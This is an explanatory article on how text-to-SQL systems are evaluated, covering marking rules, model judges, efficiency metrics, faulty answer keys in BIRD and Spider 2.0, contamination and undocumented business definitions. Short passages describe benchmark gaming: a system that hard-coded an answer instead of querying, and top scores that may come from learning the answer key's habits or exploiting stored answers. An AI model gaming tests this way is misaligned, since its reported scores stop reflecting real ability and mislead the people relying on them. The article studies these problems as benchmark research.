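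Developers also use these marks outside leaderboards, to decide when a system should decline to answer. Liu, Qiao and colleagues used marks from a single database to tune such a system to return wrong answers to at most 10% of questions. The experts judged that it returned wrong answers to 20.0% of questions with one model and 17.2% with the other.

### What counts as the same result

Even with the databases fixed, a benchmark needs a rule for when two result tables match. If the owner says "List our customers", the reference query might return the customer numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. A system that returns the names Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev gives a more useful answer but is marked wrong because the two tables have no values in common.

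Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, a project led by IBM, found that researchers' marking scripts differ in how they treat columns, row order and empty results. As a result, "execution accuracy" can mean different things in different papers. Spider's widely used script infers a query's columns from its text and fails on many complex queries. Most scripts also accept only one reference query per question. The toolkit combines more than a dozen measures in one program. The table applies some of its rules, and some simpler alternatives, to the shop.

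| Choice | Reference result | Predicted result | Passes under | Fails under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row order | Customers by total paid, highest first | The same rows in alphabetical order | BIRD's rule | The toolkit's strict rule |
| Duplicates | Each customer who has ordered, once | One name per order, so Ana appears three times | BIRD's rule | Any rule that counts copies |
| Extra columns | Names | Names and totals | The toolkit's subset rule | BIRD's rule and the strict rule |
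| Empty results | No rows, because May had no refunds | No rows, because the query looks for "Refunded" with a capital | BIRD's rule and the strict rule | The toolkit's non-empty rule |
| Rounding | Average paid order 33.3333 | Average paid order 33.33 | A rule with a numerical tolerance | A rule that requires equal values |

BIRD marks a predicted query correct if its result contains the same rows as the reference result. Klopfenstein and colleagues write this rule as a comparison of sets, so row order and repeated rows don't affect the mark. A system can therefore ignore the words "highest first" in a question without losing marks on BIRD.

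No setting is right for every question. Repeated names would mislead an owner who wants a mailing list, but they do no harm if she only wants to know who has ordered. A numerical tolerance of one unit is sensible for annual revenue but too loose for a count of refunds. The non-empty rule denies credit to the misspelt query in the table, but it would also deny credit to a correct query, because May had no refunds.

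For questions like "List our customers", which don't specify columns, the toolkit can store several reference queries and take the best score among them. It can also replace the predicted query's list of columns with the reference query's, which tests only whether the system chose the right rows. A difference in column order can also make a correct query fail. *A Demonstration of SQLyzr* (Abedini, 2026) describes an evaluation platform that tries simple repairs on a failed query and its result. If a repair produces the reference result, the platform reports it, so a developer can tell a formatting difference from a real mistake.

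Extra columns can account for a large share of failures. In *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026) ran 11 models 50 times on each of ten BIRD questions. Of the 5,500 results, 930 differed from the expected output, and the researchers labeled 627 cases as the right data with unnecessary columns added. The share on all of BIRD could be very different, because most of the models added an extra column on one of the ten questions.

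### Model judges

A person would accept the list of names at once, and a language model can often do the same. A model judge typically receives the question, the queries and their results, and returns a verdict. In IBM's toolkit, the judge gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and is called only when comparisons that need less compute are inconclusive. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) uses a model judge because exact comparison marked correct answers wrong because of column order or data type, and three experts checked the judge's verdicts on 600 cases. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the more general reason that people exploring business data often prefer a looser standard than strict equivalence.

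A judge's reliability depends on the model and on the information it is given. The judge in *AgentNLQ* (2026), GPT-4o, compares a system's output with the correct result and assigns one of six codes, such as "failed execution" or "correct result". It agreed with human evaluators more than 97% of the time. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) checked a judge with a harder task, because it had no reference query and saw only the schema, the question, the predicted query and the first ten rows of the result.

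A company was already using this judge, GPT-4o-mini, when Liu, Wu and Fang compared its verdicts with human labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.04 on 234 queries drawn mainly from those the judge had rejected, and 0.42 on 200 randomly chosen queries, which better represent everyday use.

About two thirds of the wrong rejections involved a column of income grades that included the codes "E" and "z". Both codes were valid in that database, but the judge treated only A to D as real grades. It rejected queries that included the other codes, although the question hadn't asked to exclude anything. In the shop, this would be like rejecting a count of March orders because it included Chloe's refunded order.

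Removing the ten result rows from the judge's prompt fixed most of these cases and raised kappa on the 234 queries to 0.37. But the judge then passed 60% of the wrong queries, up from 14%. Changing the model worked better:

| Judge | Kappa on 234 mostly rejected queries | Kappa on 200 random queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
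| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 |

Adding judges helped only if all of them were good. When Liu, Wu and Fang let GPT-5.4-mini reject a query only if GPT-4o-mini agreed, kappa fell from 0.63 to 0.57. They got the best practical result by accepting unanimous verdicts from the three stronger judges and sending the other cases to a person. This settled 89.7% of the 234 cases automatically, with a kappa of 0.79 on those cases. Some of the gain comes from leaving out the difficult cases, since a majority vote on all 234 reached 0.73.

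A judge also costs money on every question and may grade the same answer differently the next time. The Data Agent Benchmark avoids both problems by using fixed scripts. Open-ended reports have no result table to compare, so grading them depends much more on judges.

### What a correct mark leaves out

A query can return the right rows and still be slow or needlessly complex. In one of Zhong, Yu and Klein's examples, a query counts powerful cars after joining a second table that it doesn't need. The join doesn't change the count, so the query passes, but it takes longer. SQLyzr reports whether a predicted query is more complex than the reference, whether it runs much more slowly, and how much text the model had to process to write it. It can also enlarge the test databases with synthetic rows, because an inefficient query may not be noticeably slow on a small database.

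An older measure, the valid efficiency score, multiplies each correct answer by the reference query's running time divided by the predicted query's. Eizaguirre and colleagues argue that this has become uninformative, because strong models write queries that run about as fast as the reference. It also ignores the time an agent spends exploring the database and checking its work. Their replacement, VES\*, uses the total time from question to result and penalises unnecessary columns:

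VES\* = (1/*N*) Σ valid × (needed columns / returned columns) × (*T*<sub>reference</sub> / *T*<sub>total</sub>).

"Valid" is 1 if the result contains the expected data and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shop's owner asks for names and totals, and an agent also returns customer numbers, so only two of its three columns are needed. If the reference query takes 2 seconds and the agent takes 8 seconds in total, the item scores 1 × 2/3 × 2/8, or about 0.17.

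Eizaguirre and colleagues selected eight BIRD questions that almost every model could answer and measured what else differed. Some of the results, from models available in February 2026, were:

| Model | Execution accuracy | Seconds per question | Expected cost per valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 6.6 | 1.07 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 8.4 | 0.44 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 12.6 | 3.59 cents |
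| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 54.6 | 2.20 cents |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 79.6 | 1.29 cents |

Four of these models have the same accuracy, but the slowest took more than nine times as long as the fastest, and the most expensive cost about eight times as much as the cheapest. Unstable connections to the providers explain part of the delay for Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-5. With every model, the agent spent more time checking the query's syntax than on any other step, because it called the language model again to do so.

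With more data, the query itself becomes the slow part. The team also used TPC-H, a standard test of database speed whose data can be generated at any size. One of its more complex queries took 13.3 times as long on a terabyte as on 10 gigabytes, on the same cluster of 32 worker machines. Each run at the larger size cost about a dollar, so mistakes became expensive. Eizaguirre and colleagues calculate the expected cost of a valid result as

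CVQ = *C* / *p*,

where *C* is the cost of one attempt and *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. At a dollar per attempt, a model that is right 90% of the time costs $1.11 per valid result, and one that is right half the time costs $2. The formula assumes that someone notices each failure and tries again. If the shop's owner received 4 instead of 3 for her March customers, she would have no reason to run the query a second time.

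## Wrong answer keys, leaked test questions and changing data

Execution accuracy and stricter metrics compare a system's prediction with an answer key. If the reference query is wrong, a system loses the mark for a correct answer and gains it by repeating the annotator's mistake. Researchers who checked the keys of BIRD and Spider 2.0 by hand found problems in more than half of the items they examined. A score can also mislead when the key is right, because the model may have seen the test questions in training or the database may have changed since the answers were stored.

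### Auditing the reference queries

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited 498 questions from BIRD and 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow. The BIRD questions make up Mini-Dev, which BIRD's makers selected from the development set. The Spider questions were the only ones out of 547 with public reference queries.

An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model first examined each item, using the question, any supplied knowledge, the reference query and the schema. It wrote small checking queries, ran them on the database and reported whether the item was sound, at an average cost of $0.44 per BIRD question. Two of the four researchers then independently judged every item the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. They confirmed 228 of the agent's 274 flags on BIRD and 70 of its 79 on Spider 2.0-Snow.

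Next, they looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. They also added errors from an earlier check of Mini-Dev by the company Arcwise, which had found 161. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a separate manual inspection found Arcwise's corrections sound.

263 of the 498 BIRD items (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 Spider items (62.8%) had at least one annotation error. Jin and colleagues sorted the errors into four patterns. The last two columns count the items with each pattern, and some items have more than one.

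| Pattern | Real example | BIRD | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | A question about weather near latitude 26.75, longitude 51.5. The query gives the two numbers to a function that expects longitude first, so it searches the wrong place. | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or schema | A student club's events can each have several budget rows, but the query doesn't add them up. | 152 | 44 |
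| The domain knowledge is wrong | The annotators took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, although it includes kindergarten. | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables. | 78 | 18 |

These rates are higher than the share of items where a good answer would be marked wrong. The knowledge BIRD supplies with the school question defines grades 1 to 12 as K-12, so a system that followed it would match the key. An ambiguous question also has at least one reading that is marked correct. But people mostly reviewed what the agent had flagged, so the audit probably missed some errors.

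Jin, Choi and colleagues published an earlier version, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, at a conference in January 2026. It gave the same rate for BIRD but 66.1% (80 of 121) for Spider 2.0-Snow. They had examined the questions as they stood before July 2025, when Lei and colleagues reworded some to remove ambiguities. The later version uses the annotations of 20 August 2025, so the rewording probably accounts for most of the difference.

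### Scores and ranks after correction

To see how much the errors affect a leaderboard, Jin and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions and corrected the 48 that had errors. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 pieces of supplied knowledge. In six cases they also changed the database, because a wrong query would otherwise have returned the right result.

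One of these questions was about the driver with the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorted lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:05" because text sorting compares one character at a time. The question also didn't specify the year of the race or whether the answer should be a name or a number. Jin and colleagues rewrote the question and the query, then added a made-up 11-minute lap so that any query sorting the times as text would fail.

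They ran 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard on both versions of the 100 questions. Relative to the original scores, the changes ranged from a 7% fall to a 31% rise. In percentage points, the largest fall was from 56% to 52% and the largest rise was from 62% to 81%. Twelve systems improved and four got worse. The ranks moved by five places on average, and by up to nine:

| System | Rank on the original questions | Rank on the corrected questions |
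|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

The conference version tested only five systems. Their scores changed by between −3% and +31%, and their rankings moved by up to three places.

Much of the reshuffling came from small habits in writing queries. CHESS was re-marked from wrong to right on 12 questions when only the reference query changed, and on 11 of them its original query already matched the corrected one. In five of the 12, the annotators had left out `DISTINCT` when counting, the same mistake as counting Ana twice because she placed two orders in March. OpenSearch-SQL had left it out on four of the questions where the annotators had, so its wrong answers were marked correct.

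The rankings before and after correction had a rank correlation of only 0.32. The sample of 100 questions was reasonably typical, since the ranking on the original versions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set. The corrected ranking is still imprecise, because a system with a true accuracy of 70% would typically score four or five points above or below that on 100 questions. There is stronger evidence that errors affect systems unequally, since correction changed an average of 16.4 answers per system from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong.

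### Checking a query without an answer key

When a system's answer disagrees with the answer key, deciding which is wrong requires evidence other than the key. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google (2026) tested two ways of judging a query from only the question and the schema. Both use a fresh copy of a language model that has not seen how the query was produced, because models tend to overlook their own mistakes.

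A method called round-trip critique translates the query back into an ordinary question and asks a model whether the meaning has changed. For example, the faulty shop query for "How many customers ordered in March?" counts customer numbers without `DISTINCT`, so it would translate back to "How many orders did customers place in March?", which is a different question.

Synthetic execution consistency works more like a software test. A model generates a few rows that fit the schema, works out the correct answer for them, and compares it with the query's result. If the generated rows gave Ana two orders in March and nobody else any, the correct answer would be 1 and the faulty query would return 2. This resembles the test suites of Zhong, Yu and Klein, but it starts from the question and so doesn't need a reference query.

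Together, these methods flagged 64% of a strong text-to-SQL system's errors, more than standard error detectors did. A product could use them to decline to answer when a query looks doubtful, although about a third of the wrong queries would still reach users.

Alrashed and colleagues also used the methods to audit Spider, BIRD and a smaller benchmark, KaggleDBQA. More than two thirds of the system's apparent failures came from flawed labels. If a system scores 80% and flawed labels cause two thirds of its failures, its real accuracy could be about 93%, minus any answers marked correct only because they repeated the annotators' mistakes. Google sells text-to-SQL products and benefits if the benchmarks are found to be flawed, but Arcwise also found many faulty reference queries using other methods, as did Klopfenstein and colleagues.

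### BIRD-Platinum: correcting the training data

Developers also use answer keys to train models, so errors in the keys can affect training as well as scores. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's attempts at many problems, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. For text-to-SQL, the usual reward is 1 if the query returns the same result as the reference query and 0 otherwise. If the reference query is wrong, the model is rewarded for matching its incorrect result.

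*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) describes how the same four researchers corrected about 2,500 randomly chosen items from BIRD's training set to create BIRD-Platinum. An expert examined each item against a checklist before reading an o3 agent's report on it, so that the agent wouldn't influence the expert's judgment. A second expert then checked these corrections, and 16.2% of them failed.

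The experts found at least one error in 61.1% of the items. They corrected 52.1% of the reference queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the knowledge entries. One question was about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its query looked for more than 10. The researchers dropped another question, about discontinued products, because the database doesn't record whether a product is discontinued.

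The o3 agent was right about 90.6% of the errors it reported, but it found only 24.5% of those the experts found. Jin and colleagues used a similar agent to decide which items most needed human attention, so their 52.8% error rate for BIRD may be too low.

The errors visibly affected training. A model trained on the uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it. Zhu and Choi trained Kimi-K2.6, an open model, separately on the original training set and on BIRD-Platinum, then tested it on two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. Training on the original set lowered accuracy by 7.0 and 5.0 points, while training on BIRD-Platinum raised it by 7.2 and 5.0 points, although BIRD-Platinum has less than a third as many items.

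#### A different reward

Even with clean data, some queries earned a reward by matching the reference query by coincidence. The researchers ran the equivalence checker VeriEQL on rewarded queries and found that, on average, 32.8% were not equivalent to the reference. This rate did not fall as the model improved.

The model also ignored supplied knowledge in 8 of the 33 failures that the researchers examined. In one case, the knowledge defined "sodium-free" as a sodium value of 0, but the model used "less than 5".

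Their new reward is

*R* = ρ − 0.1 × (number of broken rules),

where ρ depends on two checks:

| Same result as the reference query? | Does VeriEQL find a difference? | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | 0 |
| Yes | No, or it can't tell | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 |

The rules require the model to turn each piece of supplied knowledge into a condition before writing the query, and to check each condition afterwards. A query that matches by coincidence and breaks one rule would earn 0.7. The deduction for coincidences is small because VeriEQL sometimes runs out of time or can't handle a query.

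The new reward added 2.8 points on one test set and 3.8 on the other. The rules appear to have worked as intended, since only 1 of the 23 remaining failures in a pilot came from ignoring the supplied knowledge.

#### The comparison with people

The trained model, ReViSQL-K2.6, slightly outscored the human annotators, who reached 92.96%. With a single attempt per question, it scored 93.8% on the version of Mini-Dev with corrected questions, knowledge and queries, and 91.4% on the version with only the queries corrected. Choosing among 16 queries raised the second score to 93.0%.

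With 498 questions, the 93.0% has a 95% confidence interval of about 90.4% to 94.9%, so it is fair to call it level with the human score, but not yet certain that it is higher. The annotators had also written the answer key for the test they took, so any misunderstanding left in the key counted in their favour.

Most of the remaining failures may be unavoidable for any model. Zhu and Choi attributed 69% of them to ambiguous questions, where the model chose a valid reading that differed from the answer key's. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a November 2026 survey, still describes the March version of their work, reporting 93.2% for a model built on Qwen3-235B. In the current version, that model scores 87.3% and 88.8% on the two test sets with one attempt, and the claim of matching human performance is based on a different model, Kimi-K2.6.

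### Test questions in the training data

If a language model was trained on a benchmark's questions and queries, its score can partly reflect memorization. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to prove for commercial models because their makers rarely publish the training data.

Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, looked for indirect signs of contamination in GPT-3.5. They wrote a new benchmark, Termite, with 10 databases and 202 questions, to resemble Spider's development set. They distributed it in encrypted form to keep search engines and data collectors from picking it up. To check that it was no harder than Spider, they asked ten people to choose the correct query from three options. People were right 91% of the time on Spider and 94% on Termite.

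The researchers then hid a quarter of the column names in each table and asked GPT-3.5 to fill them in. Anyone could guess some names from the rest of the schema, but a model that had seen the database before would do better. GPT-3.5 showed clear knowledge of Spider's databases. It also wrote correct queries significantly less often on Termite than on Spider, and removing structural information from the schema hurt its performance more on Termite.

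Evidence from a year earlier suggests otherwise. *Adapt and Decompose* (2023) notes that Spider's development queries are in a public file on GitHub, yet models prompted with exact fragments of that file did not continue it correctly, for example giving the tables different short names. This is stronger evidence against word-for-word recall than against familiarity, which the hidden-column test was designed to detect. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested BIRD or Spider 2.0.

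Some developers train on these questions deliberately. According to Zhu and Choi, the training data for Arctic-R1-7B, a small text-to-SQL model, included Spider's development set. That is legitimate if the developers test the model on other data, but Spider's development set is no longer a valid test of it. Lei and colleagues released some of Spider 2.0's reference queries to help people design prompts. They asked developers not to train on these queries because that could make comparisons unfair, but a leaderboard score alone can't show whether a developer complied.

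### Databases that change after someone stores the answers

Suppose a benchmark stores 200 as the answer to "How much have paid orders brought in?" in the shop. In June, Dev places an order for 30. A correct query now returns 230, and the benchmark marks it wrong. Benchmarks that use fixed copies of their databases avoid this problem, but many of Spider 2.0's databases are live public datasets that their owners keep updating.

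The AI company Emergence AI investigated this while testing its own system on Spider 2.0-Snow. In Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, it lists all 32 of the questions on which the system's result did not match the stored answer exactly. It blamed the benchmark for 28 of them:

| Cause | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The data had changed | 20 | A count of users rose from 465 to 467 |
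| The original query relied on another database system | 5 | BigQuery had a statistical function that Snowflake lacks |
| The database was no longer available | 3 | The owner had withdrawn access to road-network data |
| The system's query was wrong | 4 | It used the wrong threshold |

Some datasets keep only a moving window of recent records, so the rows behind an old answer no longer exist. In other cases a column's format had changed, or the data had never reached Snowflake. A score can therefore change from month to month even if the system and the questions stay the same. The company judged its own system's mistakes, so another reviewer might blame the benchmark less often. However, the company published the cause for each question.

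Emergence AI also released Spider2-E, a modified version of the benchmark that drops the 20 questions with changed data and the three with missing databases, leaving 524 of the original 547. It also corrects some reference queries and rejects queries in which a system has written the answer directly instead of looking it up. The company had found one such case. Spider 2.0 mainly compares results, so a query that returns the number 465 can earn the same mark as one that counts the users.

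### How a system can score 96.7% against a faulty key

The best score on Spider 2.0-Snow in September 2026 was 96.7%, or about 18 missed questions. Jin and colleagues had judged 76 of the 121 questions they could check to be faulty. The top system passed at least 58 of those 76, even if they included all its misses. If every error they found made a correct answer fail, and the questions they checked were typical, a perfect analyst would score only about 37%.

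The top system would have passed at least 58 of the flagged questions even if the sample were unrepresentative. The 121 questions were the ones whose reference queries Lei and colleagues had chosen to publish, and the error rate among the other 426 could be much lower.

On 29 October 2025, two months after the snapshot that Jin and colleagues used for their audit, Lei and colleagues repaired the evaluation software and rescored the affected systems. Jin and colleagues note that the reference queries changed the same day. The September 2026 score and the 62.8% error rate therefore refer to different versions of the benchmark. It is unknown how many of the 76 errors the update removed.

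Some of the flagged errors may also never have caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, because Spider 2.0 grades query results and a wrong query can return the right result. Emergence AI counted 1,544 stored result files for the 547 questions, nearly three per question, which suggests that the benchmark accepts several answers to many questions.

An experiment by Zhu and Choi supports one or both of these explanations. They trained a model only on BIRD-Platinum, and it scored 55.6% on Spider 2.0-Snow when it could make 128 attempts per question and return a common answer. That is well above 37%, and the model could not have learned patterns in the answer key by training on Spider 2.0's questions.

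Getting from there to 96.7% may well involve learning those habits. Jin and colleagues found seven questions where the reference query removed quotation marks from the output, although the question didn't mention this. Any answer that kept them failed. A developer who can see the stored answers would notice the pattern quickly. Emergence AI estimates that a typical Spider 2.0 question leaves 10 to 12 choices open, such as which time zone defines a day or what counts as a visit. Matching the key on nearly all of these choices would be difficult without knowing something about how the people who wrote it usually chose.

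Changing data makes the top system's score even harder to explain. If the 28 questions on which Emergence AI blamed the benchmark were impossible to get right, no system could score above 94.9%. The top system scored higher, so it must have passed at least ten of them. Lei and colleagues may have updated the stored answers or the data, or the system may have reproduced old answers that the current data no longer supports. Emergence AI warns that very high scores can come from lucky timing or from unintended exploitation of the benchmark.

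The published evidence doesn't show how much each of these explanations contributes to the gap. The revised key and the multiple accepted answers probably account for much of it, and access to the answers probably accounts for some of the rest. Someone could test this by writing new questions for the same databases, keeping the answers hidden, and running the top system on both the old and new questions.

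## Business definitions that the database does not state

The shop took three orders in March, for 40, 25 and 60, and later refunded the 60. March revenue is 125 with the refunded order and 65 without it. The schema doesn't show which figure the owner means, so a text-to-SQL system has to pick one.

The missing information can be of three kinds. One is an undocumented rule, a decision the business has made but not recorded in the database. If the shop's staff have always left refunds out of revenue, 65 is the only right answer, and a system has to learn the rule from a document, an old query or a person who knows it.

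An ambiguous question has several reasonable answers until the person asking chooses one. In describing how its staff query company data, Anthropic gives the example of counting "active" users, which depends on what counts as activity and over what period. The shop has two active customers if "active" means having ordered in May, three if it means having ordered since the start of April, and four if March counts too. Unless the shop has already settled on a definition, the system should ask the user which one they mean.

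Two similar tables can lead a system to a wrong answer even when the question is clear. Suppose someone copied `orders` into `orders_backup` on 30 April. The tables have identical columns, but paid orders total 200 in the live table and 115 in the copy, so a system has to know which one the business trusts.

### Definitions supplied with the question

BIRD supplies most of these missing definitions with the question, in a sentence or two of background knowledge. This text might specify, for example, that revenue counts only orders marked "paid". The system still has to turn that rule into a query condition, but it doesn't have to detect that a rule is missing or search for it.

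LiveSQLBench requires more of the system, because one entry in its knowledge base can depend on another. For the shop, one entry might define a valuable customer as someone with net revenue above 45, and a second might define net revenue as the total of paid orders. A system that follows both entries returns Ana and Dev. A system that reads only the first and adds up every order would also include Chloe, whose total is 80 when her refunded 60 is counted.

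Some companies keep such definitions in a semantic layer, a file that gives each business measure one approved formula. *GROUND* (2026) tests whether systems follow one. Of its 100 questions, 70 have reference queries that software generated from the semantic layer. Those queries always agree with the definitions, so the benchmark can't reveal whether a definition is wrong. It also includes questions that a system shouldn't answer immediately. For the ambiguous ones, the correct response is to ask for clarification.

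### A simulated user who can answer questions

A system can also get a missing definition by asking for it. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made clear tasks from LiveSQLBench unclear by replacing a precise condition with a vague phrase such as "elderly people" or by deleting an entry from the knowledge base. Sometimes the deleted entry was in the middle of a chain, so a system could find the business term and the raw measurements but not the formula connecting them.

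For each planted ambiguity, the annotators recorded the part of the correct query that resolves it. In the shop, they might change "customers whose paid orders total more than 45" to "our good customers" and keep the condition on the total as the hidden clarification. A language model then plays the user and explains the condition if a system asks what "good" means.

A simulated user can spoil the test by giving away the answer, so Huo and colleagues built one that works in two stages. A model first classifies each incoming question as about a planted ambiguity, reasonable but about something else, or inappropriate, such as a request for the correct query. It then writes a reply, refusing the inappropriate questions. On 2,100 test questions, ordinary simulators mishandled up to 67.4% of those they should have refused, and the two-stage version cut this to as little as 2.7%.

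The team also had people play the user on 100 tasks with seven models. The models' success rates with people correlated at 0.84 with their success rates under the two-stage simulator built on GPT-4o, and at 0.61 with those under the ordinary version. Seven models is a small sample for a correlation, but the two-stage simulator seems to rank systems roughly as people would.

The full benchmark has 600 tasks, each with an ambiguous request and a follow-up that the system sees only if it gets the first part right. It has two settings. In the conversation setting, a system may ask one question per planted ambiguity plus three more. It then submits a query and gets one chance to fix it. In the agent setting, it chooses among nine actions, including reading the schema, searching the knowledge base and asking the user, and each action uses part of a fixed budget. The table shows the share of tasks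 on which a model got both parts right.

| Model | Conversation setting | Agent setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.33% | 10.33% |
| o3-mini | 15.83% | 8.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.17% | 12.67% |
| GPT-5 | 8.67% | 17.00% |

These scores date from October 2025, and several generations of stronger models have appeared since. The comparison between settings will probably hold up better. GPT-5 did best when it could explore and close to worst when it had to hold a conversation. It could write the SQL but had asked the wrong clarifying questions. Its success rate rose significantly when Huo and colleagues gave it the clarifying exchanges that two other models had conducted.

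In the agent setting, 60.87% of the models' actions were submitting queries or asking the user, the two most resource-intensive actions. Comparatively few were reading the knowledge base or the schema, which suggests that the models asked users about things that were already written down.

Unlike a real user, the simulated user always knows exactly what it wants. The shop's owner may never have decided whether an active customer is one who ordered this month or this quarter. A good analyst would then explain the options and their consequences, but BIRD-Interact has no way to reward this. Benchmarks are starting to measure asking questions as a separate skill, though. *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in tasks that require cleaning and reshaping data.

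### Private company databases

*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) uses databases that a language model could not have seen in training. Its three data warehouses have 812 tables in total and belong to an academic institution's IT department, a research laboratory's computing team and a residential facility. Security rules limited the researchers to one month of query logs and reports, which yielded 254 usable questions. The other 8,874 questions are synthetic. The researchers extracted common patterns from the real queries, had GPT-5.2 combine them into new queries, and had experts check each result.

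One BEAVER question is about rooms in the "Stata building". The table of rooms identifies buildings only by number, so a system has to search a separate table of buildings and recognise that "Ray and Maria Stata Center", number 32, is the right one. To find the classes taught in those rooms, it must also work out that the column `FCLT_ROOM_KEY` in one table matches `MEET_PLACE` in another, although nothing in the schema connects them.

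Among seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, the best result was 11.4%. It came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ReFoRCE, an agent that explores columns and votes among several candidate queries. With GPT-5.2, ReFoRCE scored 10.8%, and 30.1% when the team gave it the right tables, join columns, filter values and a breakdown of the question into steps. ReFoRCE had scored 62.9% on Spider 2.0.

The breakdown by type of question suggests that missing business knowledge does not explain these low scores. The table gives ReFoRCE's average accuracy over all seven models.

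| Type of question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple query, needs domain knowledge | 32.0% |
| Complex query, needs no domain knowledge | 7.2% |
| Complex query, needs domain knowledge | 5.4% |
| Real questions from the logs | 8.2% |

Long, nested queries hurt accuracy much more than unfamiliar terms did. BEAVER's reference queries average 317 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 37 for BIRD, and execution accuracy gives no credit for a query that is nearly right. Much of BEAVER's domain knowledge, such as the number of the Stata building, can also be found in the database with enough searching, whereas nothing in the shop's two tables shows that the staff exclude refunds from revenue.

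#### Anonymization and its damage

The organisations' privacy policies required the team to anonymize values in the tables and queries of every public release. Anonymizing can damage the features that make the data worth testing on. If the released table of buildings gave the Stata Center an invented name but the question kept the old one, no system could find the building's number, 32. If anonymizing changed a room code in one table but not in another, a correct join would lose the rows with that code.

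The experts ran the simplest synthetic queries to check that each returned something. If they ran them on the anonymized copy, this would catch a join that finds no rows, but it would still miss a join that finds only some of its rows. Chen and colleagues don't estimate how many questions anonymization affected, so an unknown part of the low scores may come from damaged data.

#### Questions with several right answers

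BEAVER's annotators were told to remove ambiguity, and at least two students and two database administrators reviewed each question. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi, 2026) used a language model to sort the 209 questions in an earlier version of BEAVER. The model still classed 95 as open-ended, meaning that several different queries could reasonably answer them. One asks for rooms associated with subjects that computer science students "can enroll in", which could mean required courses or any course open to them.

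Akgül and colleagues then had a model judge compare their system's queries with the reference queries, without telling it which was which. On the open-ended questions, the judge preferred the reference query 61.1% of the time, preferred the system's query 28.4% of the time and rated both adequate 7.4% of the time. Scoring against a single reference query therefore probably marks some good answers wrong, but these results don't support their stronger claim that the system matched human quality on these questions.

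#### Invented companies

Real warehouses are hard to obtain and publish, so some researchers simulate companies instead. *SynthCorp* (2026) generates simulated companies to test whether an agent can find the authoritative table and work out what business terms mean. Its developers focused more on the tables' descriptions and relationships than on making individual values realistic. *Era by Eon* (2026) simulates the business applications of a fictional financial technology company, where an agent might need to know what the sales team means by "committed pipeline".

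Simulating invented companies avoids the privacy problem, and because code computes the answers, nobody has to guess what an annotator intended. But the people who write the simulator also write its business rules, which are likely to be tidier than those a real business accumulates over ten years.

### Definitions recovered from past queries

If an analyst's query for March revenue filters out refunds, it records the rule that revenue excludes refunds, even if that rule is written nowhere else. *Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 1 December 2026) reports the most direct test so far of how much such queries help.

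Sikaria's team works for a company that serves customers with messy data, and it tested its own agent on the company's sales and marketing records. The company's software generated the context that performed best, so the company has a commercial interest in the result.

The benchmark has 107 questions that employees had asked, each with a single correct answer. The team found each answer by running a correct query on a frozen copy of the warehouse and checking the result against a dashboard the business already trusted. It then put the questions to the agent in more than 150 runs, changing one kind of context at a time. When comparing kinds of context, it kept the model, questions, SQL tool and step limit the same. Code graded the answers, requiring counts to match exactly and amounts to be within half a percent.

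One question was how much sales pipeline (the value of possible future deals) a conference had influenced. Given only the table definitions, the agent gave an answer 4.4 times too high. It counted a deal once for each person from the same customer account, and it included deals that had begun before the conference and people who had registered but never came. The marketing team knew to avoid all three mistakes, but the rules for avoiding them were not in the tables.

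| Context given to the agent | All 107 questions | The 61 that need a join |
|---|---|---|
| Table definitions only | 32% | 11% |
| Documentation, hand-written semantic views or an ontology (a formal map of business concepts) | At most 44% | At most 18% |
| Metric definitions mined from analysts' past queries and checked against the warehouse | 83% | 82% |

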